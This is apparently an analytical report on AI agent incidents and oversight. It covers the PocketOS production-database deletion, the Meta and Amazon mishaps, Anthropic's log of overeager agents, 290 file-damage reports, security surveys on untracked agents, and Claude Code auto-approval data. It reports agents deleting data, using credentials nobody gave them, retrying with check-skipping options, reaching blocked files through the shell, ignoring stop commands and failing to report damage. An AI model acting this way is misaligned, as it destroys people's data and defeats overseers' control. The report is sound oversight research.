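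Meta says nobody mishandled user data. Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that a footer marked the post as automated, that the employee's own reply showed they knew this, and that the agent only answered a question. Clayton said the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had known better or made other checks. Clayton may be right, but that is also a reason not to rely on people to catch an agent's mistakes.

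The agent had slightly more access than it needed, because it could post on the forum when the task only required reading it. Removing that permission might not have prevented the exposure, since the engineer could have read the same wrong answer in private and passed it on. The employee who followed the advice exposed the data using their own access rights. As Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, the agent "just needed a human to trust its output".

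The agent posted its answer without needing approval. An approval step would have helped only if the engineer had spotted the error or decided not to publish the answer, and the employee who later acted on the advice did not spot the error. The clearest cause is the model's poor judgement, both in getting the answer wrong and in publishing it without being asked.

The incident shows that a person can be in the chain without checking the agent's work. The employee who followed the advice had a problem to solve and took the answer as help. People are much less suspicious in that position than when they are asked to allow or refuse a command. The case therefore provides little evidence about how well permission prompts work.

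Amazon's retail business had a similar mishap at about the same time. After several outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that one involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This statement, too, was a rebuttal of the Financial Times. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a document prepared for an internal meeting originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. The executive in charge wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

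NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset" across 335 critical systems, during which engineers need two reviews before a change goes live. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Both statements can be true if the two reviews apply to every change, whether or not the engineer used AI.

### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

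PocketOS is a small company whose software runs the bookings, payments and vehicle records of car-rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the company's production database. The next day its founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

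The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach the service. The token also allowed every other operation in Railway's programming interface, including deleting volumes, and Crane says the token creation process gave no warning of this. The agent deleted the volume with a single command, which took nine seconds.

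The backups also seemed to be gone, because Railway kept them in the same volume. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails while people arrived to collect their cars.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, accepts the main points. The token had the broadest access that Railway offers, and the programming interface carried out the deletion immediately. If someone had deleted the volume from Railway's website, the company would have waited 48 hours and let them undo it. Railway has since applied the same delay to its programming interface. It also recovered the data, so the loss that Crane described after 30 hours was not permanent.

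Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have chosen a safer token. Crane says that every Railway token effectively has unlimited permissions. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the process did not make clear which to pick. Those tokens limit where the holder can act, but unless they also limit which operations the holder can perform, a token for managing the production site's domains could still have deleted the production database. Crane therefore wants Railway to let customers restrict tokens by operation as well.

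Excess access is the most obvious cause. The task was in staging, so the agent needed no access to production. The person who assigned the task didn't give the agent a token, but the agent could read the files on that person's machine, and one of them contained a token with access to the whole account. An inventory of the permissions PocketOS had deliberately given its agent would not have included that token.

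The role of approval is harder to judge. Crane complains that Railway asked for no confirmation, but does not say whether Cursor was allowed to run commands without a prompt. If a prompt had appeared, it would have shown the word `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier, a string of letters and digits. A careful reader ought to have stopped at the word "delete", but could not have known from the identifier that the volume held live customer data.

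The model's judgement was poor, since it searched for a credential that nobody had given it and used it to delete something. Crane emphasises the agent's written "confession", which listed the rules it had broken and included a claim that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation that need not match whatever led to the action. One of the quoted rules bans destructive Git commands, which doesn't literally cover deleting a Railway volume, although the intention behind the rule is obvious.

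Railway's 48-hour delay gives someone the chance to notice and reverse a mistaken deletion, which may help more than another prompt. The three causes remain. A token can still be too broad, nobody has to approve the deletion, and the model may act just as rashly next time. The delay also wouldn't help if an agent had already sent a password to a stranger.

### Anthropic's log of its own agents' mistakes

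Like the agent at PocketOS, an agent in Anthropic's internal log went looking for another credential. After hitting a login error partway through a task, it began searching settings files for other tokens instead of asking for permission. Anthropic also mentions an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another that attempted migrations, which are changes to a database's structure, on a production database. Anthropic attributes the upload, the attempted migrations and the deletion of branches from the server to an "overeager" model taking initiative that the user did not intend. Such actions, which the agent can take but the user has not authorised, are called overreach.

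Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour from honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test one. If the agent's explanation to Crane was accurate, the PocketOS deletion involved both. An instruction to ask before doing anything risky may restrain an overeager agent, but an agent that mistakes the system for a test one has no reason to treat the action as risky.

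Anthropic published several examples adapted from the log to illustrate what its automated approver should block. Limits on access could have stopped most of them as well:

| What the user wanted | What the agent did | An access limit that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean up old branches | Issued a command to delete branches on the server | A token that cannot delete branches |
| Finish a task that had hit a login error | Searched settings files for other tokens | No other credentials within the agent's reach |
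| "Cancel my job" | Tried to delete the job with the most similar name | Permission over the user's own jobs only, which would still allow the wrong one |
| Debug a script | Wrote a command to post the script to an outside code-sharing service | No uploads to outside services |
| Release a change that had failed a check | Tried again with an option that skips the check | A server that enforces the check itself |

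The job cancellation is harder to prevent with access controls. Someone who runs several jobs needs permission to cancel any of them, and an access system cannot tell which one they meant. It can protect other people's jobs, but the only safeguards for the user's own jobs are a model that asks for confirmation and a person who reads the job's name before agreeing.

These examples are useful because they come from everyday work and include attempts that may have done no damage, which newspapers rarely hear about. But Anthropic selected them to explain a product that would block such actions, and it does not say how many entries the log contains.

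### What 290 reports of damaged files have in common

The largest systematic collection of cases in this section covers only what agents do to files. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, gathered 290 public reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for bypass mode.) Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of software vulnerabilities. The reports concern 13 products, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and OpenAI's Codex (61). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

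Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 point out a flaw without showing that it had any effect. To classify them, the researchers analysed 100 by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output and refined their definitions.

One report could have several causes. The software around the model, which is supposed to block harmful actions, contributed to 218 reports, the model itself to 168 and the user to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without approving them. In 31, the user was asked for approval but given too little information to make a sensible decision. These add up to 111, six more than the 105 reports in which the user was a cause, so six reports must involve both problems.

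Even a short approval prompt can be uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains to run. In an example with a longer prompt, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex displayed a dense shell script and offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that rewrites files in place. Accepting would have created a broad rule allowing later `sed -i` commands to run without approval.

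Users sometimes turned off protection for a sensible reason and then left it off. One person using Cursor disabled its delete protection so the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues attribute much auto-approval to fatigue from answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Experiments on reviewers are a better test of that explanation than complaints written after an accident.

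No category covers excess access as such, but the location of the damage gives a rough idea of its importance. Among the 207 reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks, 42% of those with a known location involved harm outside the agent's project, to system files, personal files or secrets such as keys. An agent confined to its project folder could not have done this. In the rest, the damage was inside the project, where the agent usually needs permission to write, so least privilege at the folder level would not have saved those files.

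Confinement also has to cover every route to a file. In 77 reports the agent's software restricted its built-in tools but not the command line. An agent that could not open a file with its reading tool could print the same file with a shell command. Blocking particular commands is only partly effective, because a filter has to cover all the many ways to delete a file. A restriction in the operating system, or on the server that holds the data, avoids this problem because it applies to the file itself.

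Poor judgement by the model was common. In 130 reports, it took an action that did not match what the user wanted, such as deleting files it should have archived or renamed. One model tried to delete a file named "~", but its command deleted the user's home directory, because "~" also stands for that directory.

In 56 reports, the model failed to follow explicit instructions. In 28 of these, the software had removed the instruction from the text available to the model when it condensed a long session, so a cleverer model alone would not have fixed the problem. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* describes an earlier incident in which Summer Yue, a safety lead at Meta, watched an agent delete emails against clear instructions and ignore commands to stop.

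The reports end in March 2026, and newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes. The findings about access should stay relevant longer, because a token grants the same permissions whichever model uses it.

### Why the number of incidents is not a risk

Auto-approved cases make up 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%, but this share cannot establish that removing prompts is dangerous because there is no count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose, for simplicity, that the other 210 reports all came from sessions with prompts. If 28% of all sessions ran without prompts, those sessions produced reports at the same rate as the rest. If only 5% did, they produced reports about seven times as often. If 60% did, they produced reports only about a quarter as often, and the same 80 cases would make auto-approval look safer than prompts. Even this calculation overstates what the data can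 show, since 83 of the reports describe flaws with no demonstrated harm.

How people report problems also affects which causes appear in the reports. People who file GitHub issues are usually telling developers what is wrong with their product. They have less reason to mention that they had turned off the prompts, which may be part of why software failures outnumber user failures two to one.

News coverage favours spectacular losses, and reports of them have continued. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an alleged deletion by Claude Code, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* covers an agent with access to a production server. The number of such stories could grow even if agents were becoming safer, because people are using them for much more work.

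Many accounts also come from people and companies with something at stake. Amazon sells Kiro. Crane had lost data and contacted lawyers, while Railway had customers to reassure and used its reply to recommend its own tools for agents. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did harm without an attacker, and Cyera sells software to protect companies from agents. Zhong and colleagues built a file system designed to close the gaps their study identifies.

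Accounts from interested parties can still be true, and their admissions against their own interest are especially useful. Amazon had reason to defend its systems, but it agrees that the engineer's role was too broad. Railway agrees that Crane's token had more access than the work required. Excess access is therefore the best-supported of the three causes in those two cases. The evidence about approval is much weaker, because neither company's account establishes whether anyone saw a prompt before the agent acted.

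Some accidents are never reported. According to The Stack, AWS publishes a full post-mortem only about once a year, and most companies have less reason than AWS to publish anything. Other accidents may be recorded as human error, since an agent using an engineer's token can leave the same log entries as the engineer. The agent may not reveal the mistake either. In 68% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as though nothing had happened. Most users in their sample noticed the damage at once, but users who never noticed damage could not have reported it.

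## Surveys and interviews: what security teams can see

A company can trace a mistake to an agent only if somebody knows the agent exists and can identify its actions in the records. Security firms and industry groups published about a dozen surveys in 2026 on whether organisations can do this. The share claiming some form of visibility ranged from 21% to 84%, partly because the surveys asked different questions.

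### How an agent drops out of view

Suppose Dana Okafor, who manages a customer-support team, has to summarise the week's complaints every Monday. The company's office software includes a tool for building agents, so Okafor describes the job in a few sentences and has a working agent by lunchtime. The company approved that software years ago and nobody buys or installs anything new, so nothing prompts a security check.

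The agent inherits access in the simplest way, by signing in as Okafor, so the company never issues it an account. Access reviews go through a list of accounts, so they miss the agent. The reviewer checks Okafor's account and rightly confirms that a support manager needs to read complaints.

Okafor then connects the agent to the customer database, so it can look up who is complaining, and to the team's chat, so it can post its summary. Okafor is allowed to use both. But the agent can now read customer records and post messages that sixty colleagues will see, and nobody in security has considered that combination. The database and the chat service record all of the agent's actions as Okafor's.

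A year later Okafor leaves. If the agent relies only on Okafor's account, it will stop when the company closes that account, and the team may learn only then how much they depended on the agent. But if Okafor created a separate key for the database, that key may still work, and the agent can keep running without an owner.

Security teams call this a shadow agent, meaning one that runs in an organisation without their knowledge. Okafor hid nothing, although the name suggests concealment. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), organisations most often find such agents among internal scripts, custom assistants on language-model platforms, business software with built-in automation, and developers' own workflows. People use these to do routine work quickly. The Alliance adds that a company is unlikely to formally retire an agent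 it never formally adopted.

### One log entry, two possible authors

Suppose the database log contains this entry from shortly before Okafor left. The format is invented, but the problem is a common one:

```
02:14:07  user=d.okafor  action=export
          table=complaints  rows=4200  result=allowed
```

Either Okafor or the agent may have exported the complaints. The hour suggests a program, but some people work late, and an ordinary scheduled script would leave the same entry. An investigator would have to ask Okafor or look for traces elsewhere, such as in the agent builder's run history.

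To settle the matter, the log would have to record who acted, for whom and on which task. With the field names that GitHub uses for agents, the entry would look like this:

```
02:14:07  actor_is_agent=true  user=d.okafor
          agent_session_id=7f31c2  action=export
          table=complaints  rows=4200  result=allowed
```

The entry now shows that an agent acted. It also shows whom the agent acted for, as GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026) explains. An investigator can use the session number to find the task that produced the export and separate Monday's summary from anything else the agent did that night.

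Even the fuller entry does not show whether Okafor asked for the export. *Who was the agent acting on behalf of?*, a blog post by the security firm Cantina, points out that GitHub's audit log omits the prompts a user sends to Copilot on their own machine. Without the prompt, an investigator cannot tell whether the user requested an action or the agent overreached.

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, can restrict what agents do as well as label their actions in the log. Many agents reach other services through MCP servers, programs that pass on their requests using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. When an agent uses an MCP server that Amazon operates, AWS automatically adds markers to every resulting call. Administrators can write access rules that check these markers. For example, they could let an engineer delete a database but refuse the same request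 from the engineer's agent, even though both use the same role.

This works only if the agent's calls go through a server that tags them. Companies that run their own MCP servers have to change the code to add equivalent tags, according to AWS News' *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol* (2026). An agent that runs terminal commands with the engineer's credentials bypasses MCP servers, so its calls look like the engineer's.

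### More activity than anyone can sample

Even with perfect labels, someone would still have to read the log. Suppose an analyst checks 20 of the customer records opened under Okafor's name each day. If Okafor opens 40 records, the analyst has an even chance of catching a single one that Okafor should not have opened. If the agent raises the total to 4,000 and the analyst still checks 20, that chance falls to 1 in 200.

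The agent also creates new material to check. A summary that quotes a customer's medical complaint is as sensitive as the original record, but the database's restrictions don't apply to text in a chat channel or a spreadsheet. In a Palo Alto Networks survey of 2,800 security executives and practitioners in ten countries, 40% said that governed data had ended up in ungoverned AI tools (Riley, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*).

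Security teams respond much more slowly than AI agents can act. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 chief information security officers by the security company Trellix, in which detection and response took 15 hours on average. An agent that opened one record a second would open 54,000 in that time.

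The number of identities to watch is also growing. Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1* reports that ratio from another Palo Alto Networks survey, in which companies expected their number of AI agents to increase by 85% within a year. Agents are only some of the 109 machine identities per human, and an agent like Okafor's isn't counted because it has no identity of its own.

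### Whose identity agents use

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports the fullest survey of agents' identities. The Cloud Security Alliance conducted it online in January 2026 and received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

One question was how an agent's identity is typically represented when it performs an action:

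| How the agent is identified | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity, meant for a piece of software | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| Its own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

These shares add up to 174%, so respondents must have been able to choose several answers. They are also shares of organisations, not of agents. A company with 500 agents that have their own identities and one agent that runs under its builder's identity could be counted in both the 36% and the 31%. The table therefore doesn't show what proportion of agents borrow a person's identity.

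The survey's best-known figure needs even more care. The press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), reports that 68% cannot clearly tell agents' actions from people's. The 68% are all the respondents who didn't say they could do so "very clearly", and some of them may manage well enough. The same survey also had a more reassuring result. In it, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever started them, though only 25% agreed strongly.

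The press release also reports that 85% of organisations use agents in production, but 18% of respondents said they used no agents at all, so at most 82% could have them in production. Either different people answered the two questions, or some respondents answered about agents they did not have. The discrepancy is small, but it is a reason not to rely on any single percentage.

Of the respondents, 19% said agents often inherit access meant for a person or another system, 33% said they sometimes do, 29% said rarely or never, and 19% were unsure. A third did not know how often their organisation replaces the credentials its agents use. Respondents have no obvious reason to exaggerate this ignorance, and it matters because a stolen credential works until somebody replaces it.

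Security teams were the main owner of agents' access in 28% of organisations, development teams in 21% and IT in 19%, while 9% had no clear owner. A security team may therefore have much less visibility into the agents that developers run than into those it set up itself.

Palo Alto Networks' larger survey had similar results. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* that 53% of engineers log agents' actions under their own identities or personal access tokens. It is less clear how often the 40% in the title have this problem. Pogorelec writes that these organisations "have been unable" to reconstruct an agent's actions, which could mean it happened once, whereas Riley writes that they are unable to. The difference matters because a company that failed in one investigation is in a much better position than one that would fail in all of them.

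### Agents the security team had not known about

In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) released a survey commissioned by Token Security, which sells identity security for agents. Of the organisations surveyed, 68% reported high visibility into their agents, yet 82% had discovered in the past year at least one agent or workflow that security or IT had not known about. The figures total 150%, so at least half of the organisations must have given both answers.

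The Alliance calls this misplaced confidence. That may be true of many respondents, but a team that had just installed a discovery tool and found three unknown agents could also give both answers honestly. The survey's phrase "agent or workflow" could also include fairly simple automation with no language model.

Other surveys about similar discoveries produced very different numbers. In Palo Alto Networks' survey, 99% of respondents had found "ungoverned AI" in the past year, though only 9% could discover and classify it automatically. In a survey by Illumio, which sells software that divides networks into isolated segments, 26% said an agent or AI tool had connected to systems without security approval (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). The two figures may not conflict, because an employee's use of an unapproved chatbot might count as ungoverned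 AI without being an unapproved connection.

Some surveys ask how many hidden agents an organisation has. In one by the Cloud Security Alliance, 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. Respondents could have counted the agents they had found or guessed at the rest, and an organisation that had never looked would have little basis for a count or a guess.

Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 750 enterprise leaders for AvePoint, a data-management company, and 21.1% said they could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. The share unable to tell whether employees were using unsanctioned AI tools rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026. Visibility may have worsened, or more people may have realised how little they could see.

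Retiring agents seems to be a particular weakness. Only 21% of the organisations in the Token Security survey had a formal process for it. An agent like Okafor's would probably not be covered by even a good process, because the people running the process would first need to know the agent existed.

### How the answer changes with the question

The Illumio survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets shows how wording affects answers within a single group of respondents. While 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported the results in October.

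Surveys by other companies have produced still lower figures. Rubrik, which sells data backup and recovery, surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, and IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* notes that Rubrik's authors think respondents overestimated their visibility. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* reports that Gravitee, which sells software for managing connections between programs, surveyed 919 executives and practitioners. Stojan (2026) reports in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* that Arkose Labs, an anti-fraud company, surveyed 300 enterprise leaders in February.

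| What respondents said they had or could do | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 84% | Illumio, in Zorz |
| High visibility into agents and autonomous workflows | 68% | Token Security, in Cloud Security Alliance |
| See and audit every action an agent takes | 49% | Illumio, in Zorz |
| Distinguish agents' actions from people's very clearly | 32% | Aembit, in Baron |
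| Very confident of proving that an agent caused an incident | 26% | Arkose Labs, in Stojan |
| Full visibility into the agents in their environment | 23% | Rubrik, in IDM |
| Visibility into what agents are doing as they run | 21% | Gravitee, in OODA Loop |

The surveys had different respondents, so the table cannot prove that wording alone explains the spread. Still, it makes sense that most security staff can see some of what their agents do, and that far fewer believe they could reconstruct everything an agent did.

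People also seem to judge their own agents more favourably than agents in general. In Baron's survey, 74% agreed that AI agents often receive more access than they need. But when the security company Cequence and the research firm Enterprise Management Associates asked IT and security leaders about their own agents, 94% were confident that those agents did not have too much access, while only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. The 33% figure is more useful than the 94% figure because it describes what organisations do.

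Zorz also reports that 70% of Illumio's respondents now let AI decide or act in cases where, a year earlier, a person would have had to approve. A company could truthfully answer yes if it lets an agent sort support tickets but still checks everything else, so the figure doesn't mean that most organisations have stopped asking for approval.

The Cloud Security Alliance reports that, in the Token Security survey, 13% of organisations let their agents act fully autonomously. Another 53% let them act alone on low-risk tasks but keep human review for riskier ones. In total, 66% let agents do at least some tasks alone, close to the 70% in Illumio's survey who let agents act without sign-off. The two surveys are compatible, though the 13% figure on its own makes unsupervised agents seem much less common.

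Illumio's respondents were more cautious about specific powers. Only 29% were comfortable letting AI deploy code changes without supervision, and 26% were comfortable letting it grant or revoke access. The second figure is perhaps more worrying, because an agent that can grant access could create the excess permissions that a security team is trying to remove.

Respondents also tended to agree with least privilege without relying on it. While 69% said limiting what AI can reach matters more than predicting every threat, only a quarter named a defined list of permitted actions among their two main controls. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that it is hard to say what a new agent should be allowed to do, so companies put off restricting it until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio has a commercial interest in selling such restrictions, but Nandakumara's explanation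 is consistent with how hard it is to specify in advance what an agent will need for its task.

### What practitioners describe in interviews

Survey answers seldom explain how an organisation got into its position. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and experts at companies that were expanding their use of agents. Simple tools for building agents had let some companies create thousands of them, many built by employees without technical training.

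The interviewees worried that agents usually run in their creator's "user context", with the creator's highest level of access. One interviewee in healthcare described a colleague with access to protected health information (PHI) building an agent and sharing it with someone who lacks that access: "now I get access to the PHI by using that agent". Like the earlier example involving code branches, this is a confused deputy problem.

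An agent can also pass the information to another agent with less clearance. Interviewees feared losing track when a company's agent contacts a supplier's agent, which may then contact a fourth or fifth party. The company's log could show only the first exchange.

Nearly all the interviewees wanted an inventory first, recording which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are still active. "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex," one said. They also wanted each agent to have a card, like a nutrition label, listing its tools and giving evidence that it has only the access it needs.

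For investigations, practitioners wanted a list of an agent's actions and a record of the permissions it held when it made a decision, so that a reviewer could compare what the agent could do with what the task needed. They also valued traces of the model's reasoning. The database entry for Okafor's export, for example, would show what happened but not why. However, such traces call for the same caution as the PocketOS agent's "confession".

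Elsayed and Jones also surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance. About 80% rated automatic blocking of agents that break policy as critical or highly critical, and 76% said the same of audit trails. For human oversight of high-impact decisions, the paper reports only the share who chose "highly critical", which was 40%. This excludes those who chose "critical", so it doesn't show that executives care less about human oversight than about automation.

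Ten interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Both researchers work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they thank the company's governance experts for perspectives that informed the findings. But Microsoft's documentation supports the healthcare example, since it describes the same arrangement and warns about it. The interviews add evidence that people responsible for sensitive records see it as a current problem.

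### Which findings hold up

Nearly every survey sponsor sells a product that addresses the problem its survey found. That affects which questions sponsors ask and which answers they put in the headline, as with the 68% in Aembit's press release. Respondents have a different incentive, because a security chief who reports being unable to audit agents is admitting a gap in their own work. Such admissions therefore deserve somewhat more weight than claims of good visibility.

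The samples are a harder problem. People who worry about agents may be more likely to answer a survey about them, and no margin of error corrects for that. It is possible to see how much it would matter, though. Suppose organisations with a given problem were twice as likely to respond as those without it:

| Finding | Reported share | Share after correcting for that bias |
|---|---|---|
| Run agents under a person's identity (Aembit) | 31% | 18% |
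| Log agents' actions under developers' identities (Palo Alto Networks) | 53% | 36% |
| Found an unknown agent or workflow in the past year (Token Security) | 82% | 69% |

A twofold difference is an assumption, and the real bias could be larger. If the bias is twofold, all three problems are still common, though many engineers, rather than most, log agents under their own names.

The finding about borrowed identities also holds even though respondents cannot see hidden agents. They can check how the agents they know about sign in, and the hidden ones probably borrow identities more often, because setting up a separate account usually alerts somebody in IT. Product documentation supports the finding too, since several widely used tools let agents run under the identity of their user or builder.

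The finding that organisations keep discovering agents they had not known about is also fairly reliable, because respondents were reporting what they had found rather than estimating how many agents remained hidden. The 82% figure could be too low, since teams that never search will find nothing. The figure doesn't show whether the agents were dangerous or how many were simple workflows.

It is hard to tell agents from people when the agents use someone else's credentials, because a log that records only the account does not show which of them acted. This difficulty is well supported, but how often it causes an investigation to fail is much less certain. Palo Alto Networks' 40% figure is the most direct evidence, and the two descriptions of it differ on whether the failure was occasional or general.

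One of the few measured figures comes from Arkose Labs. Stojan reports that the company examined visits by AI agents to customer-facing websites and classified 77.4% as legitimate. Of those, 97.7% gave no verified information about which agent was visiting or on whose behalf. Arkose made the classification itself and sells protection against unwanted visitors. The result suggests that even legitimate agents rarely give outside websites verified identification, but it is little evidence of how employees' agents behave inside a company.

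The incident rates are much weaker evidence. In the Token Security survey, 65% of organisations had an agent security incident within a year, while Gravitee's figure was 88%. Illumio's was 76%, but its question also covered warning signs and could include an AI recommendation that would have created a risk if followed. The surveys don't share a definition of an incident, so their figures cannot be combined or used to show a trend.

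The surveys also do not show whether agents have made visibility worse. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same respondents about ordinary scripts and shared accounts. A team that cannot audit every action an agent takes may never have been able to audit every action of a backup program either. Agents could still be the greater concern because they choose their actions as they work.

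## Usage records and interviews: how the approval step is given up

The maker of an agent can count how often users let it act without asking, even though a security team may have to guess how many agents its own company runs. Anthropic has published the most detailed counts, from Claude Code. Many users turned off permission prompts by choice, and since August 2026 most new sessions have started without them. It is harder to tell from these records whether people who give up the prompts still supervise their agents in other ways.

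### More auto-approval, more interruptions

The data in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) come from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval by default and users had to turn the prompts off themselves. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

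Interruptions also became more common with experience. Anthropic counted them by turn, a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users supervise differently. Beginners rarely need to interrupt the agent because they can refuse an action at the prompt, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, someone who no longer answers dozens of routine prompts has more attention for important moments.

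But users could also have become less attentive. Without prompts, a user who objects to what the agent is doing has to interrupt it, so the interruption rate could rise even if users objected less often overall. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but none of the five most common causes was specifically a dangerous action.

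The comparison also involves different people. Anthropic included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted fewer approval prompts from the start.

The rise in interruptions suggests that many experienced users still watch their agents some of the time, but it is weak evidence that they would stop a harmful action before it happened. The deletion at PocketOS, for example, took nine seconds. Interrupting works better when an agent spends half an hour on the wrong approach, but only if somebody is watching. By January, the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes.

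### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Anthropic took the contrast as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 97% of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate was 93% when auto mode was still optional, so refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%. But users who disliked prompts could by then switch to auto mode, so the group still answering them may have changed too.

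The comparison with plans is less telling than it seems because rejecting a plan is a different kind of act from rejecting a prompt. In Claude Code, the option is labelled "No, keep planning", and the user can then tell the agent what to change. A plan also contains many decisions. If users object to 3% of individual decisions and a plan contains 16 independent ones, the chance that they object to at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. The whole gap could therefore arise even if users read plans no more carefully than prompts. Researchers can test attention more directly by planting a dangerous command among the prompts, as Anthropic did with 1,053 paid testers.

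Users' settings are better evidence of how they give up approval, because a setting records a decision to stop being asked. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. Some of these may run in isolated environments, as Anthropic recommends, but the figure doesn't count those separately. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point used bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command.

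Allow rules can remove nearly as much. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written at least one for shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through a language interpreter such as Python. The second kind is just as broad, because an agent can write a Python program that deletes branches on the server and then run it under the rule. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all these users or only of those who wrote rules. Depending on which it is, 48% or about 24% of active users had a rule broad enough to run any code.

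### How the default changed

Claude Code went from asking about nearly everything to asking about very little in eight months:

| Date in 2026 | Change in Claude Code or other Claude apps |
|---|---|
| Before 24 March | Claude Code asks before every file edit and shell command unless the user changes the settings |
| 24 March | Auto mode arrives as an optional preview on the Team plan |
| 10 July | Auto mode becomes available to all Claude Code users, who still have to choose it |
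| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans |
| Late October | Anthropic begins making it the default in most other Claude apps on those plans |
| By late November | It is the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan |

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) gives the first two dates on which auto mode became more widely available. Enterprise customers had longer to prepare. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, Enterprise sessions and those run through outside cloud providers still started in manual mode. *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that auto mode was the default on every plan by 23 November.

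Enterprise administrators can still turn auto mode off. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, start in manual mode by default, as do automated runs in recent versions. With nobody present to answer a prompt, those runs block any action that needs approval unless the user has approved it beforehand or set up another way to decide.

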